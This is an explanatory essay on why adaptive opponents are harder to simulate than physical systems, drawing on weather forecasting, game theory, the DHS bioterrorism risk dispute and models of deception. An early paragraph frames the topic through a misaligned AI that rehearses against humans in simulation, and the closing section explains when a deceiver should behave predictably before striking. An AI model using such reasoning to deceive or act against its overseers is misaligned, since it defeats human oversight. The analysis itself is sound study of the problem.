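# Why simulating adaptive opponents is harder than simulating physical systems

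## What separates an opponent from a physical system

A simulation projects how a situation may unfold, so that people can test a plan before acting on it. Suppose a hurricane and an enemy commander threaten the same harbour. The harbour authority runs a weather model, concludes that the eye will probably pass to the east on Thursday, and moves the ships west. Moving them does not change the storm's track. A naval staff runs a computer combat model or a wargame (a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions for at least one side), concludes that the commander will probably attack from the east on Thursday, and also moves the ships west. The commander has scouts who may see the move, and he may then attack from the west instead. He may even have feinted eastward to prompt the move, or guessed from the last two raids where the staff would send the ships.

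The commander is an adaptive opponent, a party with its own aims that chooses its actions based on what it sees the planner do or expects the planner to do. The hurricane is a physical system, like a bridge or the tides. People study such systems with physical simulations, which are models that compute how a system governed by fixed laws will behave from a given starting state. Simulations of opponents can be just as detailed and expensive, but the two kinds differ in how far the planner can rely on a good test result.

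The question arises for AI because a system whose aims conflicted with those of the people around it might get only one attempt at acting against them, since a failure would put them on guard or lead them to switch it off. It could not learn by trial and error in the world, so it would have to rehearse in simulation, with humans as the adaptive opponent. The danger it posed would depend partly on how well that rehearsal carried over to real people. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some predictions cannot be made at any level of intelligence. They think it likely that these include important aspects of human behaviour, which would make people harder to manipulate. Whether a much more intelligent planner would need exact predictions at all is a separate dispute.

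### How a weather forecast earns trust

Weather forecasting shows what it takes for people to rely on a simulation to the right degree. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes how the simulation works. It uses equations from classical physics for the motion of a fluid on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and energy, and the relation between pressure, density and temperature in a gas. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for the whole atmosphere, so a computer solves them approximately, step by step in time, at about half a billion points. For anything smaller than the gap between points, such as a single cloud, the computer uses an estimate of its average effect on the larger flow.

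Forecasting centres estimate the starting state from measurements, but satellites and ground stations cover the globe unevenly and make errors. The centres therefore begin with a recent short forecast and correct it until it fits the observations as well as the known errors allow. They then run the model many times from slightly different starting states. The closer together the runs stay, the more confidence forecasters can have in the forecast.

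Modelers must then validate the model by checking its predictions against what the real system does. Meteorologists do this every day around the world, which Bauer and colleagues consider a fundamental advantage over many other sciences. They estimate that forecasts gain about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has tracked the skill of its forecasts since 1981. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that the centre's three-day forecasts now misplace tropical cyclones by slightly under 150 km on average, the smallest error so far. The share of its temperature forecasts with a large error fell from about 7% to 3% in twenty years.

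Hurricane forecasters have an equally public record. The US National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of its individual official Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, and Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, count 347 forecasts in the 2024 season. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the Center's track forecast from four days earlier was off by about 11 nautical miles, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview*. That one forecast could have been lucky. The average five-day error for Melissa was around 100 nautical miles, about half of what had been typical over the previous five years, so a harbour master who knew the record would have planned for an error much larger than 11 miles. CIRA's *New Publication*, a notice from a research institute that works with the Center, reports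 that the 2025 Atlantic track forecasts beat the recent average at every range, but that hurricanes that strengthened very fast hurt the intensity forecasts.

Forecasters also know roughly how far ahead they can forecast, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the starting state grow until they swamp the forecast. In the simplest model, the error doubles every *d* days, so a starting error *e* becomes *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. With a doubling time of five days, an error of one degree grows to two degrees after five days, four after ten and eight after fifteen. Halving the starting error extends the forecast by five days, and extending it another five days requires halving the error again. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

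The prevailing view is that the real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones and then spread to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how smaller starting errors grow faster at first, so even a nearly perfect measurement allows forecasts only a limited number of days ahead.

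The usual figure for that limit is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute this figure, which they trace to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues that found errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. They searched for the starting states from which GraphCast, a forecasting model trained on past weather data, would best reproduce weather that had already happened. For 732 start times in 2020, the adjusted starting states cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. In a subset of 61, adjusted over a longer window, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days. Some of this gain comes from cancelling GraphCast's own faults, since the same starting states reduced a different model's error by at most 21%. The method also requires knowing the outcome in advance, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether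 anyone could find such starting states in real time. The limit is therefore unsettled, but researchers can debate it by running models against the same recorded weather.

### Three premises about physical systems

This whole practice rests on three premises, which are so familiar in physics that people seldom state them:

- Constancy: the laws that govern the system are the same in use as they were in the tests.
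- Repetition: people can repeat a test as often as they like, and the results add up.
- Indifference: the forecast has no effect on the system that it describes.

The equations that govern air do not change over time. Hurricanes differ, but they all follow the same laws, so several hundred forecasts a year amount to several hundred trials. Forecasters can also rerun the forecast for a past day. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that was badly wrong over Europe. Researchers traced the error to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were sparse. When they reran the forecast with that region held close to its observed state, the error over Europe fell by about half. Weather also does not react to forecasts, so publishing a hurricane's predicted track does not change its course.

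In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener drew the same distinction using two devils. The Augustinian devil stands for human ignorance. Uncovering what it hides may take all of a scientist's ability, but it can't hide the same thing again. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so he bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it if he notices that someone has begun to work it out. Wiener considered nature Augustinian. A physicist can take as long as an experiment needs, because nature won't change in response to the method, and so is judged by their best moments, while a chess player depends more on their worst ones, because the opponent can punish a single mistake. Wiener added that scientists are easy to dupe in war and politics because they are used to treating the other side as honourable.

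Four abilities make an opponent Manichaean in this sense, and each of them breaks one of the premises.

An opponent who reacts breaks constancy, at least as far as the planner can observe it. The naval staff's records describe how the commander behaved while the ships lay in the east. When the ships move, he faces a new situation, and the old pattern may end because a plan that relied on it has begun. Reaction alone is a limited problem. If the commander always reacted by the same rule, a staff that could try every plan against him would eventually learn the rule, much as an engineer learns how a machine responds to its controls, but real staffs have records of only a few plans.

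An opponent can also break constancy deliberately, to deceive. A commander who knows that the staff is watching can behave one way under observation and another in battle. More data may then make matters worse, because after observing ten feints to the east, the staff will be more confident in its mistaken prediction of an eastern attack than it was after two.

A trial against an opponent who learns cannot be repeated exactly, because each encounter shows the commander something of the staff's methods. Yuna Huh Wong describes a related problem with wargames in RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016). The same game with the same players may turn out differently on another occasion, in ways that are not easily understood. Repeated runs of a computer model can also differ, but analysts can usually know how and why.

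Unlike a physical system, an opponent can anticipate a forecast and act against it. The commander can work out what the staff's model would predict about him and then do something else, even if he hasn't seen a single ship move. The forecast can fail even if nobody outside the staff has read it, as long as the commander can guess roughly what it contains.

### What "harder" means

"Harder" here means only that success in tests is weaker evidence of success in use when the other side is an adaptive opponent. How much weaker depends on how many of the four abilities the opponent has and how strong they are. A chess beginner who grabs every undefended piece is easy to simulate. The beginner is far more predictable than rain three weeks from now, and test results transfer almost as well as they do for a storm. Physical systems can also be extremely difficult to simulate. No weather model resolves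 turbulence down to its smallest eddies, and nobody will be able to score a climate forecast for 2100 until long after governments have acted on it.

Test results also carry over poorly to new conditions in some physical cases, including the newest weather models. These models learn from about forty years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of solving the equations of physics. They do better than physics-based models on the usual scores. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, put the typical reduction in error at 5–15% for ECMWF's own system. Yet Haiden and colleagues observe that the lead of such models tends to shrink over time unless they are retrained on recent data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which they fail on extremes without precedent in the record.

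Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that a model can score well even when its physics is poor. They ran four published versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, but it showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version came much closer to the error growth seen in physics-based simulations, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. They trace both results to training data that leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. This omission helps forecasts a few days ahead. They worry more about its effect on long-term climate models, because simplified experiments with missing variables have already failed to reproduce how a system responds to an external change.

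The premise of constancy still holds in these cases, because the laws of the air did not change. The model failed because it learned a summary of the record instead of those laws. A simulation of an opponent has only such a summary to learn from, since nobody has equations for an enemy commander. An opponent who finds out where the planner's data end also has a reason to act outside them, whereas a record-breaking storm falls outside the training data by accident.

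The commander's brain also obeys the laws of physics, so simulating every neuron could in principle restore the planner's premise of constancy. But Heninger and Johnson point out that individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If that chaos makes tiny uncertainties grow until they affect behaviour, a coarser model will lose what matters. They regard it as unsolved whether the brain as a whole works like this. No staff has a neuron-by-neuron simulation, so staffs can measure only habit and doctrine, and a commander can change both over a weekend.

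### Matching pennies

The children's game matching pennies shows the difficulty in a simple form. Two players each place a coin under a hand, heads or tails up, and reveal the coins together. One player, the Matcher, wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny to the other if they differ. The table gives the Matcher's result.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
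|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Matcher shows tails | −1 | +1 |

This is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose the Matcher has a record of a thousand rounds in which the opponent showed heads 60% of the time. A simulation built on that record would be easy to write and would fit the data perfectly. The best strategy in the simulation would be to show heads every time, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round. Checking that strategy against the recorded rounds would confirm the average, with a total gain of 200 pennies. Then the Matcher starts to play that way, and after a few rounds the opponent notices and switches to tails. From then on, the Matcher loses a penny every round instead of gaining the predicted 0.2, even though the game has only four possible outcomes and no significant physics.

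In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation it may meet, and a best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. Always showing heads is the Matcher's best response to an opponent who favours heads. The opponent's best response to that is always to show tails, which the Matcher should answer with tails, which the opponent should answer with heads, and the cycle repeats. Trying to think more steps ahead than the other player therefore never settles which side to show. In a later essay, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener considered players in a game like checkers who try to allow for the best reply to the best reply, and so on without end. He called this task impossible and saw no reason to think it the best policy against an opponent with the same limitations as oneself.

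The circling stops at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium if both players pick a side and stay with it, because in each of the four outcomes the loser would have done better with the other side. It has one if the players may use mixed strategies, which pick among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

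Let the Matcher show heads with probability *p* and the opponent with probability *q*. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the Matcher's average gain per round:

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

If the Matcher flips a fair coin, *p* is ½, the first bracket is zero, and the average gain is zero whatever *q* is. An opponent who always shows heads matches the coin half the time, and so does one who alternates. If the opponent flips a fair coin, the second bracket is zero, so the average gain is again zero whatever the Matcher does. When both flip, neither can gain by doing anything else, so the pair of fair coins is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one because, if the opponent favoured either face, the Matcher's best response would be to show that face every time, and the opponent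 would then want to switch to the other face.

The coin-flipper's guarantee covers opponents with all four abilities. It holds even against someone who knows that the player is flipping a coin, provided that nobody can see or influence the flip. The opponent cannot react to the result before the coins are revealed, deceive a player who ignores what the opponent does, or learn anything useful from past flips. Even an opponent who anticipates perfectly can conclude only that heads and tails are equally likely. The coin-flipper is guaranteed to break even only on average, and will often finish a hundred rounds ten pennies up or down. Flipping a coin also means giving up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Against a child who always shows heads, the coin-flipper still only breaks even, while a player willing to predict the child, and to risk being wrong, would win a penny every round.

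## Opponents who react to the plan

A presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years. For the first assessment, in 2006, DHS borrowed a method that engineers had developed for accidents. It also asked the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, to review the work. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), the council advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected several faults. One of the main faults was that the assessment treated the attackers' choices as chance events. DHS rejected the council's verdict, and the argument continued in journals until at least 2011. Because both sides were working on the same problem, the dispute offers an unusually direct comparison between planning against chance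 and planning against an opponent who reacts.

### Event trees

The borrowed method is probabilistic risk assessment, which began with nuclear reactors. An analyst starts with something that could go wrong, lists what could happen next, assigns each possibility a probability, and continues until every path ends in some amount of damage. The branching diagram of these paths is called an event tree. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities along it, and its risk is that probability multiplied by the damage at its end. The system's risk is the sum of the risks of all the paths.

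Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's main cooling pump fails once in ten years, that the backup pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and that the operators miss the alarm one time in twenty. All three happen together about once in 20,000 years. If the resulting accident would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. A second backup that also fails one time in a hundred, independently of the first, would cut the expected loss to $5,000 a year, so the owner should be willing to pay up to $495,000 a year for it.

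That last step compares two plans using the same failure rate for the main pump, which is valid because the pump fails equally often whether it has one backup or two. A saboteur might respond to the second backup by waiting for a day when both backups are out for repair, or by cutting the power cable instead of attacking the pumps.

DHS's tree had 18 stages and covered 28 biological agents, including anthrax. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five of the reviewers, describes how it worked. Dozens of weapons experts supplied probabilities, such as how likely terrorists were to select a particular target, select a particular pathogen and manage to acquire it. Computer models estimated the deaths from an attack. DHS then ranked the agents by risk to guide spending on countermeasures.

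### The committee's objection

Some of the branching points in this tree are chance events in nature or technology, such as how far a disease spreads, and others are decisions. The committee complained that DHS had treated both the same way, and that the probabilities it assigned to the terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much damage each choice would do. In its summary, the National Research Council wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst should work out what the attacker would want to do, given the defences the attacker can see, and derive the probability from that.

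Attackers look for the gap in a defence. The committee's example was Pan Am Flight 103, which a bomb destroyed in 1988. By its account, the bombers checked in a bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. The bag went through Frankfurt to London Heathrow, and neither airport inspected it because each assumed that someone had already done so in Malta. Even perfect screening of the bags checked in at Heathrow would not have stopped it.

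Parnell and colleagues also apply the objection to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to aeroplanes as the weapon. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have produced a risk that looked negligible. This argument is weaker than they suggest, because any single path through a large tree has a small probability, and the paths can still add up to a large risk. The example is a better objection to the ranking, because an attacker who wants many deaths will choose the branches with the most deaths, and small probabilities can move those same branches down the list.

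### One budget against two kinds of threat

If the committee was right, a defender should spend money differently against an enemy than against chance, even when the sites and possible losses are the same. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out the best way to divide a budget in each case, assuming that every unit of money reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it reduces damage the most on average when facing chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site or sites when facing a strategic enemy.

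Suppose two sites would lose 100 and 60 if struck, and the defender has ten units of budget, each of which cuts the loss at one site by 5. If the strike is random, it hits the first site with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. A unit spent on the first site then saves 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, and a unit spent on the second saves 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the defender should spend all ten on the second site. An enemy who can see the defences and wants to do as much damage as possible will instead strike whichever site would lose more.

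| Units on first and second site | Loss if first is struck | Loss if second is struck | Average loss against chance | Loss against the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 100 | 10 | 28 | 100 |
| 3 and 7 | 85 | 25 | 37 | 85 |
| 9 and 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 and 0 | 50 | 60 | 58 | 60 |

The best plan against chance loses 28 on average, but it loses 100 against the enemy. The best plan against the enemy puts nine units at the first site and one at the second, and it loses 55 whether chance or the enemy strikes. The first eight units reduce the loss at the first site from 100 to 60, the same as at the second, and the last two units go one to each site. If the tenth unit also went to the first site, the enemy would switch to the second and do 60.

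Golany and colleagues add that neither solution matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to expected losses. In the example, the two undefended sites would lose 20 and 48 on average, so a proportional split is roughly 3 to 7. That split leads to a loss of 37 against chance and 85 against the enemy, so it is not the best plan against either.

If the 0.2 and 0.8 came from a record of where the enemy had struck before, a planner who relied on it would be in the same position as the Matcher in matching pennies. Based on that record, spending everything on the second site would give an average loss of 28, but the loss from the next attack would be 100.

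### An attacker who does research

The enemy in that example has to see the defences to exploit them. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that secrecy would still not solve the problem, because an attacker may also learn something about his own options before he acts.

In their example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know at the outset that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can either prepare heavily for one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or prepare lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, and these preparations don't change his chance of success, so he would ignore them even if he knew about them.

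A conventional analysis predicts plan B, since 60% is higher than 30%, and recommends preparing heavily for B. This is correct if the attacker learns nothing more, because heavy preparation for B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while light preparation for both plans saves an average of 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Now let the attacker find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and he uses it. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy preparation for B still saves 540,000 lives on average, because it helps only when he uses B. Light preparation for both also helps when he falls back on A and succeeds:

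0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

It is now better to prepare for both. The original plan fails because the defender used the 60% chance his experts gave B to predict a choice that the attacker would make later, when he knew more. The experts made no mistake in their estimate, and the attacker did not spy on anyone.

Research changes the recommendation only if it can change the attacker's choice. Brown and Cox consider weaker research that would revise B's chance to 80% or 40% and A's to 35% or 25%. Even B's lower figure of 40% exceeds A's higher figure of 35%, so the attacker chooses B whatever the research finds, and the conventional recommendation stands.

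A defender usually doesn't know what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox therefore recommend collecting all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender does know into an "uncertainty set". In the example, the probability of attack A is 0 if the attacker can learn nothing useful, 0.4 if he can test B, and 0.3 if he can test both and prefers A when both would work. The defender chooses the plan whose average loss is smallest in its worst case across this set. This is robust optimisation, which is similar to the cautious play that game theorists recommend in zero-sum games. Their figures give the following average numbers of deaths.

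| What the attacker can find out | Prepare heavily for A | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

With light preparation for both, average deaths never exceed 144,000, while heavy preparation for B can lead to 342,000. But if the attacker knows nothing useful, a defender who prepared for both loses 60,000 more lives on average than one who trusted the prediction.

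Brown and Cox also conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he then stays at home if he finds that neither will work. Their own figures support this only in part. The attacker does attack less often, 72% of the time instead of always, but every attack he launches then succeeds. Without any preparations, the average toll is therefore 720,000 deaths, against 600,000 when he has to guess. Their broader point about deterrence is sounder. A defender can sometimes prevent an attack by convincing the attacker that his options are poor, but an engineer can't prevent a pump from failing that way.

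### When the attacker reads the ranking

If the attacker learns what the defender's analysis concluded, that knowledge can influence what he does. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, avoids the bottom two because they are probably too hard, and carries out the third. His response makes the ranking wrong, since the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening.

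A different attacker doesn't know which attack would work, so he trusts the defender's experts and tries the one they consider most likely to succeed. This makes their ranking self-fulfilling, and Brown and Cox point out that a random ranking would be just as accurate, because he would follow that one too. The experts might have produced the same numbers for both attackers, but which attack is most likely depends on the attacker's decision rule, which their analysis does not include.

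A long record of attacks does not remove the difficulty either. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the defender has data on more than two thousand past attacks. Type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But the defender does not know that the attacker has been sending his elite members almost entirely on type A attacks.

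| Successes out of attempts | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do nearly twice as well with type B. Type A looked dangerous only because the better attackers were using it. If the new defences push everyone to type B and these rates hold, the overall success rate rises from about 29% to about 49%. The elite's 91% success rate is based on only eleven attempts, so a real analyst would give it little weight. The defender's data were accurate and plentiful, but they showed how the attacker had assigned his people under the old defences, and the new defences gave him a reason to reassign them.

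### Models in which the attacker chooses

The committee proposed three replacements for DHS's tree, all of which compute the attacker's choice instead of asking experts how likely each choice is. The simplest keeps the tree but assumes that, at each branching point representing a terrorist decision, the attacker takes the branch with the most expected damage. The other branching points remain random.

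The second has three stages. DHS first chooses a set of defences, *d*, which the attacker can see. The attacker then chooses an attack, *a*. Finally DHS responds with the best countermeasure, *m*, that its earlier spending has put in place, such as a vaccine it has already bought. DHS looks for the defences that achieve

min over *d* of max over *a* of min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

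For each set of defences, the model finds the attack that would do the most damage after DHS's best response. It then picks the set whose worst attack does the least damage. The third proposal treats the problem as a game between attacker and defender. It repeatedly draws the possible losses at random and counts how often each decision is best, so that the analysis still accounts for threats nearly as bad as the worst one.

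Parnell, Smith and Moxley developed a more detailed model of this kind in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010). The defender invests, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance events between these decisions include whether the attack works and whether anyone detects it in time. They found that treating the adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can produce a different ranking of the risks. Parnell said in Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009) that the hazard approach may also underestimate the risks.

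A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose an attack with agent X would kill 10,000 people and an attack with agent Y would kill 2,000, and experts expect terrorists to choose X 10% of the time and Y 90%. An event tree gives X a risk of 1,000 deaths per attack and Y a risk of 1,800, so it ranks Y as the greater risk and puts the total at 2,800. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible uses X and kills 10,000. If the defender then buys a treatment that cuts the deaths from X to 1,000, the attacker switches to Y and kills 2,000.

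Parnell and colleagues illustrated their model with made-up data too. Their result shows that the two approaches can disagree, but not whether DHS had misranked any real agent. The experts in the invented example may also have had good reason to give X a probability of only 10%, perhaps because the terrorists had shown no interest in it or did not know how deadly it was.

### The reply from DHS

DHS made a similar argument in a technical review of the committee's draft. According to DHS (2008), the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed the terrorists' aims and how they make decisions, and had considered the likely consequences. If so, the 10% for agent X already reflected a judgment about an intelligent enemy. DHS said that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had defended this possibility at a 2007 meeting, and complained that the report omitted his view.

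DHS also criticized the replacements for assuming that an attacker always picks the most damaging option. In its view, terrorists did not know enough to identify that option. Biological attacks involve many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and the US government could not always predict the consequences even after a decade of modelling. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody had any.

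In its reply, DHS noted that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and said it could not see what had since justified telling the department to stop using the results. Of the mathematical mistakes the committee alleged, DHS found only one to be real, and said it had no effect on the published rankings. DHS had also run a second, simpler analysis in parallel, which it said confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement suggests the arithmetic was sound, but it is weak evidence that DHS had predicted terrorists' behavior correctly, because two analyses from the same department can share the same mistaken assumptions.

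In 2010, Barry Ezell and four colleagues offered a more philosophical defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. In the passages that Brown and Cox quote, they argue that every probability depends on what the person stating it knows, whether it concerns an earthquake or a terrorist, so the same kind of assessment applies to both. They consider expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Steve Bennett, one of Ezell's co-authors, managed the assessment at DHS. On the other side, the National Research Council lists Parnell as its committee's chair and Brown and Cox as members, and Parnell had been presenting one of the proposed replacements at conferences.

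### How far the two sides really disagree

Ezell and his colleagues are right that a defender can put a probability on an enemy's choice. Brown and Cox do this themselves when they calculate their figure of 576,000. They give the attacker a 60% chance of using B and a 40% chance of using A, then multiply by the consequences, as an event tree would. A tree with an extra branch for the attacker's research would have produced the same number. Brown and Cox explain that they consider it important to model what the attacker may learn, and that they don't consider it impossible.

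The critics' argument holds when the defender uses the probabilities to choose between plans. An analyst who thinks carefully about terrorists' aims may give a sound estimate of what they will do against the present defences. But a ranking used to direct spending must also account for what they will do after the money has moved, which requires a separate set of probabilities for each plan. However well its analysts understood the enemy, DHS could not reuse one set of probabilities across plans the way the reactor engineer could reuse one failure rate.

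DHS's objection to the all-knowing attacker is also correct as far as prediction goes, but the committee replied that its models were not meant to predict. An appendix to its report describes the three-stage model as "prescriptive, rather than descriptive", and the committee noted that if the terrorists wanted something other than maximum deaths, the defender would only do better than the model indicated. In the example with two sites, the 9 to 1 split does guarantee that the defender loses no more than 55 in any attack. But if the enemy habitually strikes the second site 80% of the time, the defender loses 27 more on average with that split than with the plan built on the enemy's habits. Whether the guarantee is worth that extra loss depends on how much the defender trusts the habits to last.

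Both sides also agree that the attacker's own view of his options is what counts. Brown and Cox say that attack probabilities depend on what he knows or believes, and DHS says that a realistic model would need the consequences he perceives. Later researchers built on this. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) reports that most work on counterterrorism decisions since then has used game theory. It describes a hybrid method, adversarial risk analysis, that drops the assumption that each side knows what the other knows. The defender states how uncertain he is about the attacker's aims and beliefs, works out the attacker's best choice for each possibility, and uses the results to calculate the attack probabilities. The method uses expert judgment as an input, as DHS wanted, and treats the attacker's choice as an output, as the committee wanted.

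The hybrid still depends on the defender's assumptions about the attacker's thinking, and biological attacks have been too rare to test those assumptions. Meteorologists can compare two forecasting methods by running both for a season and counting the errors. DHS and its critics had no comparable record of attacks, so neither could show that its method was better at anticipating real attackers.

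## Opponents who deceive

A longer record of attacks would not have settled the argument between DHS and its critics, because attackers have some control over what goes into it. An opponent who knows that a planner is watching can supply false evidence for the planner's simulation. Even if the planner fits the simulation carefully to that evidence, it may model behavior the opponent faked.

Deception means shaping the evidence from which the other side builds its model. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) similarly defines it as misleading people or computer systems by manipulating beliefs and information. Deception differs from secrecy, which withholds evidence, and from noise, which is evidence that is wrong by accident. A commander who hides his tanks in a forest is keeping a secret, but if he puts rubber tanks in a field, he is deceiving. If a scout miscounts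 real tanks in fog, the error is noise, and sending more scouts will help because their mistakes partly cancel. Sending more scouts to the field will only produce more reports of the same rubber tanks. Forces often combine secrecy with deception, as the opposing force did in the US wargame Millennium Challenge 2002 when it planned for concealment and ambiguity.

### How much a signal reveals

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a signal *E* from a party that may be hostile or harmless, it reads:

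P(hostile | *E*) / P(harmless | *E*) = [P(hostile) / P(harmless)] × [P(*E* | hostile) / P(*E* | harmless)]

The odds after the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal from one kind of party divided by its probability from the other.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbouring country means to attack, which is odds of 1 to 4. The neighbour then holds a military exercise near the border. A harmless neighbour would do this with probability 0.7 to train its army, and a hostile one would do it with the same probability to give an innocent reason for moving troops. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.7 = 1, so the planner's odds stay at 1 to 4.

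Watching more exercises doesn't help if a hostile neighbour would end each one peacefully, just as a harmless one would. If the chance of an attack was 20% before the first exercise, it is still 20% after the tenth. But a planner who believes that each peaceful ending halves the odds of an attack will put them at 1 to 4,096. The ten exercises cannot correct this mistake, because it lies in the planner's assumption about what a hostile neighbour would do.

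A signal is informative when it is harder for a hostile party to send than for a harmless one. Suppose the neighbour moves its ammunition back to depots far from the border. A harmless neighbour loses little by doing this and does so with probability 0.8. A hostile one would have to postpone its attack by weeks, so the probability is only 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1/0.8 = 1/8, which lowers the odds of an attack from 1:4 to 1:32, a chance of about 3%. If the ammunition stays at the border, the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and the chance rises to about 53%.

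Even a costly signal is only as reliable as the estimate of what the hostile party would sacrifice to send it. If a surprise attack became valuable enough, a hostile neighbour might accept the delay, and the ratio would move back towards 1. The absence of a costly signal can mislead too. In most models of a crisis, a strong state sends a costly signal to prove that it is not bluffing. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* points out that a strong state gains tactical surprise in a war if its enemy thinks it is weak, so it may choose to look weak during the negotiations.

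### When to spend a deception

A deceiver can usually fool the same victim only a few times. A double agent has to send mostly true reports to stay credible, and one large lie may expose him. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should risk losing a resource like this by using it, and when it should save it for something more important. His examples include cracked codes, spies, new weapons and sudden changes in standard procedures.

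In Axelrod's model, events occur one after another, with varying stakes that the deceiver cannot influence. He proved that the best rule for models of this type is to wait while the stakes are below a certain threshold and to use the resource the first time they reach it. He illustrated the rule with a die, and the values he gives fit a game in which each roll sets the stakes in dollars. A player who waits pays the number shown and rolls again, while a player who uses the resource collects double the number and ends the game.

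| Use the resource at | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | $7.00 |
| 2 or more | $7.80 |
| 3 or more | $8.25 |
| 4 or more | $8.00 |
| 5 or more | $6.00 |
| 6 only | −$3.00 |

The best threshold is three. A player who rolls a two can collect $4 now or pay $2 to play again, which is worth $8.25 − $2 = $6.25. A player who rolls a three can collect $6 or wait for $5.25.

When a die sets the stakes, they vary too little to reward much patience. Suppose instead that the stakes are $1 on 99% of occasions and $1,000 on the rest, with the same rules. Using the resource at the first opportunity yields about $22 on average. Waiting for the large stakes costs $99 on average and then pays $2,000. The deceiver therefore behaves predictably through about ninety-nine small occasions. A victim whose simulation predicts more of the same is right each time, gaining about $99 in total, and then loses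 $2,000 when the large stakes arrive.

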